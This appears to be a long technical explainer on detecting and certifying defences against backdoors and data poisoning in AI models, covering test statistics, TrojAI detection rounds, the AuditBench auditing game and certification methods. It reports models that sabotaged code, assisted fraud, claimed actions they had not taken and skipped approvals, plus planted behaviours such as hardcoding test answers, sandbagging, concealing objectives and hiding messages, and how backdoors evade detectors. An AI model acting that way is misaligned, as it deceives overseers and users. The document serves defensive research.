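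Agents also cause harm without an outside attacker. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data or coached whistleblowers. Some failures appear only in long tasks. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits longer and more gradual, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals.

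Whether a test can find the backdoor in a poisoned agent can depend on the software around the model. The planted command that Hu and colleagues studied appeared when an agent worked with a certain file path, so a tester who only chatted with the model would be unlikely to see it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension of Petri that runs the target inside real coding tools, such as Claude Code, with their actual prompts and tools. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead describes audits that continue from public records of real coding sessions. These sessions contain ordinary file names, error messages and company names that an auditor might not think to invent, so they seem more likely to contain a trigger that occurs in normal work.

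### What it means to find no failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester tries n of them, chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the tester sees one failure, and to about 6.3/n with two.

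| Independent tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 129, as in the browser test of Opus 5 | 2.3% |
| 362, as in a Petri 2.0 run | 0.8% |
| 8,000, as in a week of red teaming | 0.04% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A low limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures in use. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, so a model that answers ten million requests a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day.

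The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 3,000 were in English, they provide almost no evidence about French inputs. Attackers also don't choose their inputs at random, so a 2.3% limit for 129 browser scenarios does not mean that a new attack has at most a 2.3% chance of working.

Tests are often less independent than they look. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits of each model, made up of 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. Scores within a kind tended to be similar, so the audits held less information than 1,500 unrelated ones. A standard correction divides the number of tests:

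effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.05, the 1,500 audits count as about 250. If none of them had failed, the upper limit would be roughly 1.2% instead of 0.2%. Running the same scenario many times therefore adds less than writing new ones.

Failures the judge misses weaken the result further. If the judge catches a share t of real failures, n tests with no flags support an upper limit of about 3 ÷ (n × t) on the failure rate. With 1,000 tests and a judge that catches 80% of failures, the limit is 0.375% instead of 0.3%. This calculation also assumes that the judge is no worse at spotting the failures that matter most.

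The same formula gives the number of random prompts needed to find a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the backdoor responds to its trigger only half the time, the tester needs about six million for the same chance of seeing it respond. A secret string of five unrelated tokens might not occur in any ordinary prompt, and then no realistic amount of random testing would find it.

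### Why broad weaknesses are easier to find

Red teams and auditors choose their tests deliberately, which helps a great deal in finding ordinary weaknesses. A model that gives in to flattery will probably do so in thousands of different conversations, and a tester needs to find only one of them. Testers can also learn from partial success. If a model hesitates before refusing a request, the tester can reword it and see whether the refusal weakens. Petri's auditor does the same when it rolls back a conversation, and the search for damaging image changes uses gradients for the same purpose.

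A backdoor with a fixed trigger may give no such hints. If a model responds only to a complete five-word phrase, a guess with four correct words can produce the same response as a guess with none. A sweep can find a trigger that is a single token, but otherwise the tester has to hope that the backdoor also responds to part of its trigger or to related subjects, as some backdoors do.

The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour. Petri's judge checks for 38 behaviours, and inserting one brand name into poems may match none of them. Code with a subtle security hole can also pass if the judge checks only whether the agent was honest and followed instructions. Audits of models with known planted faults can measure how often testers miss them.

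More access narrows the search, because the tester no longer has to guess from the model's answers alone.

| Access | What the tester can add |
|---|---|
| Answers | Benchmarks, red teaming and automated audits |
| Token probabilities | Comparisons with a base model that reveal changes too small to show in a few answers |
| Weights | Gradient searches, scans for memorized poison and comparisons of activations |
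| Training data | Tests built around unusual strings, subjects and suppliers in the data |

Suppose a filter has flagged 10,000 unusual strings in a fine-tuning set. Testing each string in ten prompts takes 100,000 tests, far fewer than the three million random prompts needed to hit a one-in-a-million trigger. If the trigger is on the list and works half the time, the chance that all ten tests miss it is about one in 1,000. If it works only 1.8% of the time, as the rare string did in Hu and colleagues' largest models, ten independent tests would catch it about 17% of the time. The tester would need about 165 tests per string for a 95% chance of catching it, and more if the trigger works mainly on a few kinds of request.

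Anthropic's system card includes a review of the training data alongside red teaming and automated audits. Outside testers often see only the model's answers, so they can't build tests from the data. A developer could help them without handing over the data by searching it for them or sharing a list of flagged strings.

### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a clean red-teaming result only if they know which threat the testers had in mind, what access they had, how hard they tried, what failed and what they left out. The table gives an invented example for a coding agent.

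| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat assumed | An outsider who can edit web pages the agent reads, and a data supplier who may have planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning data |
| Access | Answers and weights, but no training data |
| Effort | Six testers for two weeks, and 2,000 automated audits of up to 30 turns, based on 200 scenarios |
| Failures | 14 confirmed by people, in 3 of the 200 scenarios, with the success rate for each after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
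| Coverage left out | Languages other than English, tasks longer than an hour, and triggers of more than one token |

The entry on effort shows that the 2,000 audits were ten variations on each of 200 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 2,000 separate tests would. The report should also name the auditor and judge, because changing either can change the scores. It should include the judge's error rates on human-labeled transcripts.

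The test report should also identify the exact model, ideally by the hash of its weights, and the system prompt, tools and safeguards used in the tests. If the developer later retrains the model or connects it to a new tool, a reader can see that the results no longer describe the product on sale.

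## Testing the defences themselves with planted poison

A filter or scanner that reports nothing may have examined clean data, or it may have missed the poison. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned a dataset, and runs a filter that never flags clean data. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the filter detects 90% of attacks, but only to about 8% if it detects 20%. The result means little until the developer knows the detection rate. Testers can measure that rate with a planted-poison test, in which they insert the poison themselves and so know what the filter should find.

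### Planting known-bad records

The simplest version is a drill on a copy of the data pipeline.

1. The testers write records that imitate several kinds of poison but have harmless content, such as false claims about an invented company. They also write clean twins, which match the poisoned records in length, subject and style.
2. They give each record an identification number that follows it through the pipeline. The filters must not see this number, because they might react to the mark instead of the poison.
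3. They mix the records into a copy of the data and run the pipeline with its usual settings.
4. After each filter, they count how many records of each kind remain.
5. They delete the copy and check that no planted record has slipped into the real training set.

Here is an invented result, with 100 records of each kind.

| Planted records | Removed by quality filter | Removed by perplexity filter | Removed by language-model judge | Left |
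|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 71 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare trigger word in ordinary prose | 22 | 3 | 41 | 34 |
| Fluent false claims | 19 | 0 | 12 | 69 |
| Clean twins | 20 | 1 | 4 | 75 |

The pipeline removed 65% of the poison overall but did much worse on false claims. It let through 69 of the 100, nearly as many as it let through of their clean twins. For two of the three kinds of poison, the quality filter removed about a fifth of the records, but it also removed a fifth of their clean twins, so it was not recognizing the poison.

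A drill of this size cannot confirm a very high detection rate. By the rule of three, showing that a filter catches at least 99.9% of one kind of poison would require testing it on about 3,000 varied records without a single miss.

The results can also help a developer estimate how much real poison is left. Suppose the pipeline catches 31% of planted false claims, and reviewers find six pieces of real poison among the records it removed. The data probably held about 6 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 19 pieces in total, so about 13 remain. This estimate works only if the real poison is as hard to catch as the planted claims.

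### TrojAI's hidden test models

Testing a scanner for finished models requires a supply of poisoned models. TrojAI, the US intelligence research program, had built 19,264 models by its final report in January 2026. About half of them contained backdoors, which the program calls trojans. TrojAI announced its plans in 2019 and started work in 2020 with image classifiers. It later added text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

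In the detection rounds that Reese and colleagues describe, the organizers usually divided the models into three sets. They published the training set so that research teams could develop detectors on it, and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Teams sent in their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on government computers without network access, so nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. A team could submit about twice a day. The organizers made the training sets smaller over time, and in some later rounds they provided only one clean and one poisoned model.

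The first main score was cross-entropy, which gives larger penalties for more confident mistakes. A detector that assigns a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned gets a penalty of 2.3, while one that assigns it 99.9% gets 6.9, although a user would reject the model either way. Teams therefore spent a lot of time making their probabilities more cautious. The program later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. If two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

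The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for weight analysis and for trigger inversion in the later rounds where they give both. Different teams supplied the figures, so small differences mean little.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
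| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach is always better. One possible reason is that weight analysis works less well when the models are more varied. The first object detection round used two model designs and a single dataset, which helps a classifier that learns what clean weights look like. The second used a variety of designs and datasets, and weight analysis did much worse. Results also depend on the quality of the software. Three teams used trigger inversion in the image round of February 2021, and their AUCs were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

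Detectors also had to be fast. In the first object detection round, they had 10 minutes per model, while older inversion methods took 50 hours on average. One team cut the inversion time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating the search on the most promising classes and parts of the image.

In the language model round of April 2024, two teams using trigger inversion reached a perfect AUC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues still consider the problem unsolved for large language models. Their version of the problem is much harder than the round and includes triggers that are ideas or the course of a conversation. The round's triggers were fixed sentences that worked at least 95% of the time. The round also had only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%.

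### Detectors that learned the test

A detector can do well by memorizing the models it was trained on, without learning what backdoors have in common. In the February 2021 image round, the TrojAI evaluators checked for this by running the detectors on the training models and on two hidden sets. One team's early detectors did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next version did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it memorized less.

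Teams could also have used the scores from repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set. Detectors tuned this way would have done better on the test set than on the holdout set, which the evaluators used much less. The evaluators found no significant difference between the two sets in the examples they examined.

Many detectors were still too specialized. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three, some that did well in their own round did poorly in the other two. One group's detectors generalized better with each round, but methods that worked on images often failed on text and took significant work to adapt.

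Combining detectors from different teams helped. In one image round, five detectors from three teams had a combined cross-entropy of 0.149 on held-out models, almost the same as the 0.148 from all 17 eligible detectors together. Guessing gives 0.69. Combinations from a single team were worse by 0.08 to 0.23. This is a good reason to use several unrelated defences, although Reese and colleagues note that the benefit varied on holdout data.

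### How strongly the backdoor was planted

Testers usually make sure that a planted backdoor works well, because one that fails would be a poor test. But a backdoor that works only some of the time can still help an attacker who gets many tries, as with Hu and colleagues' agents.

The TrojAI evaluators therefore tested the detectors on poisoned models they had left out because their backdoors were too weak. In a question-answering round, the detectors' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the official test required more than 0.75. In the language model round, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results on models with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. This second comparison used only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but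 it shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weak ones.

Backdoors with the same success rate can be trained in different ways. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely a model learned from the poisoned data while keeping every backdoor effective. They tested two inversion methods and a classifier based on weight statistics. These three detectors had identified 69% to 81% of the poisoned models in a standard set of 140 TrojAI models.

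The researchers then made their own poisoned versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. They tested three detectors on these models, which gave 18 comparisons. Backdoors trained more lightly than usual were harder to detect in 12 of them, and so were backdoors trained more heavily. In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. Changing the dataset could reduce detection just as much. One inversion method, which had found 81% of the poisoned models in the standard set, found almost none on one of the two new datasets, even with ordinary training.

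Yan and colleagues found that the failures had different causes under light and heavy training. With light training, an inversion method's search could still move toward the trigger, but the trigger's effect was too weak for the method to flag it as a backdoor. Heavy training left few gradients around the trigger for the search to follow. It also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled those of the poisoned models used to train the classifier.

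These results all come from one small model that sorts text into two classes, so the percentages may not apply to a modern assistant. But Reese and colleagues found that detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Yan and colleagues suggest developing detectors on backdoors trained at varying intensities, but they did not test this.

### Trojans that nobody planted

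Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which the TrojAI program calls natural trojans. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. A military that knew this could build a soccer field on a base so that the classifier would mistake the base for a school. The field would work like a trigger even though nobody had poisoned the classifier.

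To look for natural trojans, the evaluators identified clean models that at least half of the teams had called poisoned. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and at most 3% in the other three. In two rounds, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. Making a model more robust may therefore also make a backdoor detector more likely to flag it. In one text round, half of the misclassified models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. However, these patterns did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same features caused no false alarms.

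The evaluators then tested whether such weaknesses were as powerful as planted backdoors. They used software to design small patches that would make each clean or poisoned traffic-sign classifier misread a sign. In some poisoned models, the software found the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

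In this test, a high success rate separated planted triggers from natural weaknesses. Success rate would not identify a planted backdoor that works only half the time, since some natural weaknesses work just as often. A defender who finds a weakness of that strength may not be able to tell whether anyone planted it, but an attacker can exploit it either way. The defender therefore has reason to fix or reject the model, but only weak evidence for accusing the supplier.

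Natural weaknesses can also be hard to anticipate. In a separate experiment with satellite images, a classifier's error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The difference was about 14 standard errors, which is far too large to be chance, even though the researchers picked the most extreme of nearly 300 time windows. The experiment does not show whether the cause was the light, the location or something else that varied with the hour.

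### Audits of models with planted behaviours

TrojAI's detectors had to give each model a score. An auditor of a language model usually has to work out what is wrong with it, which is harder to test because there are so many possible answers. One solution is an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is.

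Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who had access only to the models' answers could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both games and their main drawback, which is that human auditors are hard to recruit and cannot play again once they know the answer.

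AuditBench replaces the human auditor with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including:

- flattering every user
- favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy
- passing impossible coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program
- giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic
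- hiding messages about the welfare of AI in text that it believes will train other models

The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. They planted the behaviour using either conversations in which an assistant showed it or 40,000 documents that described an assistant with it. They then trained the model on evasive answers to probing questions and, for the more resistant versions, also penalized confessions.

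The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table below shows some of the results. In the first three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

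| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| The suspect continues plain text, outside a chat (with helper) | 58.0% |
| The suspect writes the user's messages (with helper) | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the suspect's answers (with helper) | 51.6% |
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
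| Changes to the suspect's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The second tool worked especially well on the model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, but it rarely did so with ordinary chat. In effect, the model's own output contained its trigger, much as the output that Microsoft's scanner gets from poisoned models contains memorized training examples.

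The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of its audits of the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of its audits of the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had stricter training. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools gave worse results than ordinary chat, and none improved the results by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool tested only on the easiest models could therefore look far more useful than it is.

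Some tools found good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In audits of the model that cheated on coding tests, one tool identified features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. When the auditor had Petri's results, it asked the suspect model about a third as many questions of its own, and half of these audits followed up ideas from Petri that were often irrelevant, such as self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a tool by whether it helps the auditor reach the right answer. The results therefore depend partly on the ability of the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

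The benchmark also has no clean models, and its instructions tell the auditor that there is a planted behaviour to find, so it does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. The researchers developed their tools on 12 of the benchmark's models, all with the milder training against confessing, which may partly explain why the tools did better on models of that kind.

### Making the planted poison more like the real thing

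Planted poison can be easier to find than real poison. Testers often fine-tune a model on one narrow behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, recognizable part of the model's activations. A tendency picked up gradually during pretraining might be more spread out. Starting every test model from the same public checkpoint also makes detection easier, because a detector can compare each model with the original. TrojAI therefore trained its models from scratch when it could, but could not afford to do so for language models.

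Planted poison can also be harder to find. AuditBench trained its models not to reveal their flaws, while a model with an accidental flaw might describe it when asked. A real attacker may also make mistakes that a careful tester would correct, such as using a trigger that turns up in ordinary conversations. The detection rate for planted poison is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate for real attacks.

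The bigger risk is that developers adjust a defence until it catches the poison they have, and then measure it with the same poison. Hidden test sets, as in TrojAI, help, but if they contain only new examples of familiar kinds of poison, they don't test how the defence handles an unfamiliar kind. A stricter test keeps one kind out of the tuning entirely. For example, a developer with five kinds could tune a filter on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each kind has been left out once. If the filter catches 97% of the familiar poison but only 20% to 90% of the left-out poison, depending on the kind, the second result is a better guide to how it would handle a new attack.

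Each kind should also come in several strengths, including backdoors that work only some of the time. TrojAI's evaluators did this with little extra work by reusing models that had failed the entry requirements for the official test. The developer should report the detection rate for each strength separately.

Testers should prepare the clean models as carefully as the poisoned ones. If they fine-tune the poisoned models but download the clean ones unchanged, a detector can get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. A matched clean model avoids this problem because it starts from the same checkpoint and goes through the same training, with ordinary examples in place of the poisoned ones. Some clean models should also have harmless specialties, such as writing only in verse, because customers fine-tune models for all sorts of reasons. Even if the detector raises no false alarms, testers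 need about 300 clean models to show that its false positive rate is below 1%.

Some testers should know exactly how the defence works, since a real attacker may have read about it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own method this way. Developers may test their own work too gently, so it helps to include outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises organized by the US government, in which private security companies would try to poison leading AI models while teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of the developers' systems. These exercises would test access controls and staff as well as filters and scanners. The planted behaviour should be harmless, and the developer should store the poisoned models separately and delete them afterwards, so that nobody mistakes one for a clean checkpoint.

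## What can be proved about resisting and detecting poison

A planted-poison test measures how well a defence handles the kinds of poison the testers thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every kind, including those nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Some proofs establish limits on what a given number of poisoned examples can do, while others show that certain kinds of detection are impossible.

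### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate is a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to get one in three steps, without looking for the poison.

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds an example cannot move any of the others.
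2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

Each training example reaches only one model. At worst, an inserted example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. If the vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After r insertions, the lead is therefore at least

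(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) − 2r

and the answer cannot change while this number is above zero. Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign, with 70 choosing "stop" and 20 choosing "yield". After 24 insertions, the worst possible result is 46 to 44, and the answer is still "stop". A 25th could produce a tie, and then the answer depends on the rule for breaking ties.

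Deleting an example also counts as one change, but altering one counts as two because the new version may be assigned to a different part. The proof holds only if training is exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

The developer does not need to start with clean data. If the attacker contributed at most 24 examples, removing them would not change the answer, so clean data would have led to the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the poison did not cause the error.

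*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that certificates also cover backdoors. A stop sign with a sticker is a separate input with its own vote, so it needs its own certificate. A developer cannot compute that certificate before release without knowing about the sticker, but once in use, the software can check the vote lead on every input and withhold any answer whose lead is small.

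### What a larger certificate costs

The original results are for image classifiers. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still provably correct for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
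| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed about k/2, so a large certificate requires many models. But each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which shrinks the lead in the vote. Digits are so simple that the vote works well even when each model is trained on only 20 of them. On photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced accuracy and the certificate.

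*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) traces this drawback to a hidden assumption that the patterns a model needs appear in many examples. Voting works well only if that is true, and many useful patterns are rare. If only 30 photographs show a deer in snow, most of 250 models will be trained on none of them.

The vote loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn what images look like from the whole dataset and take only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

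Later methods make better use of the same data. Bagging trains each model on a random subset and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts, so each model sees more examples. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n examples for a task, no defence can make a dataset of N examples tolerate much more than N/n poisoned ones. For 50,000 images and a learner that needs 500, the limit is about 100 poisoned images. Splitting the data into 100 parts and voting already tolerates up to 50, so if the conjecture is true, better methods can improve on voting only by a constant factor.

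### Voting with language models

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. To withstand 250 insertions, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes. Even if every model voted the same way, a developer would therefore need roughly 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each part would hold 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is far too small for a useful assistant.

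A larger corpus helps here, although it barely weakens a backdoor in a single model. With 100 trillion tokens, each of 500 parts would hold 200 billion, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters. But the developer would have to run all 500 models to produce each answer, and withstanding 2,500 poisoned documents would take 5,000 models.

Voting is more practical for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249, close to the maximum of 250. Running all 500 models for one request took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds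 for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Their certificate covers attacks that produce particular harmful outputs, rather than every change of answer. That may be all a defender needs, because a language model can word a harmless reply in many ways. Suppose 50 of 100 models vote for one harmless reply, 45 for another and 5 for a harmful one. An attacker can make the second harmless reply win by changing three votes. Making the harmful reply win takes 29 changed votes, because it has to overtake both harmless replies, for a result of 34 to 33 to 33.

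Longer text is harder to certify because each token affects those that follow. Ghitu and Wicker also split a preference dataset into 20 parts and had the models vote on every token. For one model, a single poisoned example provably could not change the first token of 94.6% of answers, but on average the guarantee covered only about the first six tokens of an answer. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens extended this to about eight.

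Voting can also help against more poison than it is guaranteed to resist. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model mention Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. No certificate covers that much poison, so a different attack might succeed more often.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could control every vote.

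### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy allows the developer to train a single model while limiting how much any one example can affect it. Researchers devised it to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It requires some randomness in training, and a change to one record must barely affect the odds of any outcome. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

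P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A small ε gives strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For a defender, S could be the set of all models that respond to an attacker's trigger.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how differential privacy limits poisoning. If δ is zero and the attacker changes k examples, the privacy inequality applies k times, so the probability of a bad model can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). For example, if ε is 0.1 and clean data would produce a bad model 0.1% of the time, an attacker who changes 10 examples can raise that to at most about 0.27%.

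| Poisoned examples | Largest possible factor | Upper limit on the chance of a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | None |

The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. Guaranteeing that 250 poisoned examples raise the odds no more than tenfold would require an ε of about 0.009. With ε = 1, the limit for seven examples is already an increase of more than 1,000-fold.

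A backdoor with one particular secret trigger might arise from clean data far less than 0.1% of the time, which would make the limit more useful. But nobody can measure such a small chance, and the allowance δ grows too. According to the formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), k changed records turn it into

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

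With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds 1.4 percentage points at 50 examples. At 100 examples it adds more than 100 percentage points, so there is no longer any guarantee.

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes evidence that this weakens attacks in practice, because the gradients of poisoned data tend to be unusually large and to point in unusual directions. Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private learners. Their attacks succeeded once they could alter enough examples, but did less damage than the theory allows. Either the protection is stronger than the proof guarantees, or a better attack would have done more damage.

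Differential privacy restricts the influence of clean data just as much as poisoned data. A model that 250 poisoned documents cannot influence will also learn little from 250 accurate documents about a rare disease. Differential privacy therefore seems best suited to data where no small group of examples should matter much, such as ratings from thousands of anonymous users.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

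Some methods try to find the poison, unlike voting and differential privacy. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the trigger in such poison is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A photographer who liked putting hats on cats could have produced much the same data. Even a model trained on the original ImageNet can answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture of something else.

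If an attacker and an innocent photographer could produce the same dataset, no algorithm can determine from the dataset alone which of them produced it. Every defence must therefore rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several existing methods.

| Defence | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poisoned and clean examples have clearly different activations | The poison blends in |
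| Trigger inversion for images | The trigger is small or has a known form | The trigger is a large, ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Searching for examples that conflict with the rest | Poison does not help the model with clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Partition and vote | The important patterns appear in many examples | The model needs rare patterns |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is a model's average score on examples with a feature when k training examples contain it, the feature's strength is

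g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a trigger instead, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. As with the natural trojans in TrojAI's clean models, this gives the defender a reason to fix the weakness but little evidence against a supplier.

Detectors may still be useful, even though the argument shows that none can work on every possible dataset. Developers also usually have information beyond the data itself. If provenance records show that all the cats in hats came from one new supplier, an investigator has a reason for suspicion that the pictures alone don't provide.

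### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer, such as a company that a bank hires to build a loan classifier. They prove that for some training methods, the trainer can deliver a backdoored model that nobody can efficiently distinguish from an honest one. For every test that runs in polynomial time,

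P(the test flags a backdoored model) − P(the test flags an honest model)

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem gets larger. The test's true positive rate is then practically the same as its false positive rate, so it does no better than flagging models at random. This holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data.

The proof covers two fairly simple training methods. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For a network with a single hidden layer of random features, it assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are hard to find. A separate result applies to any classifier, provided the bank can submit inputs but cannot see the weights. In that case, if secure digital signatures exist, the bank cannot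 efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

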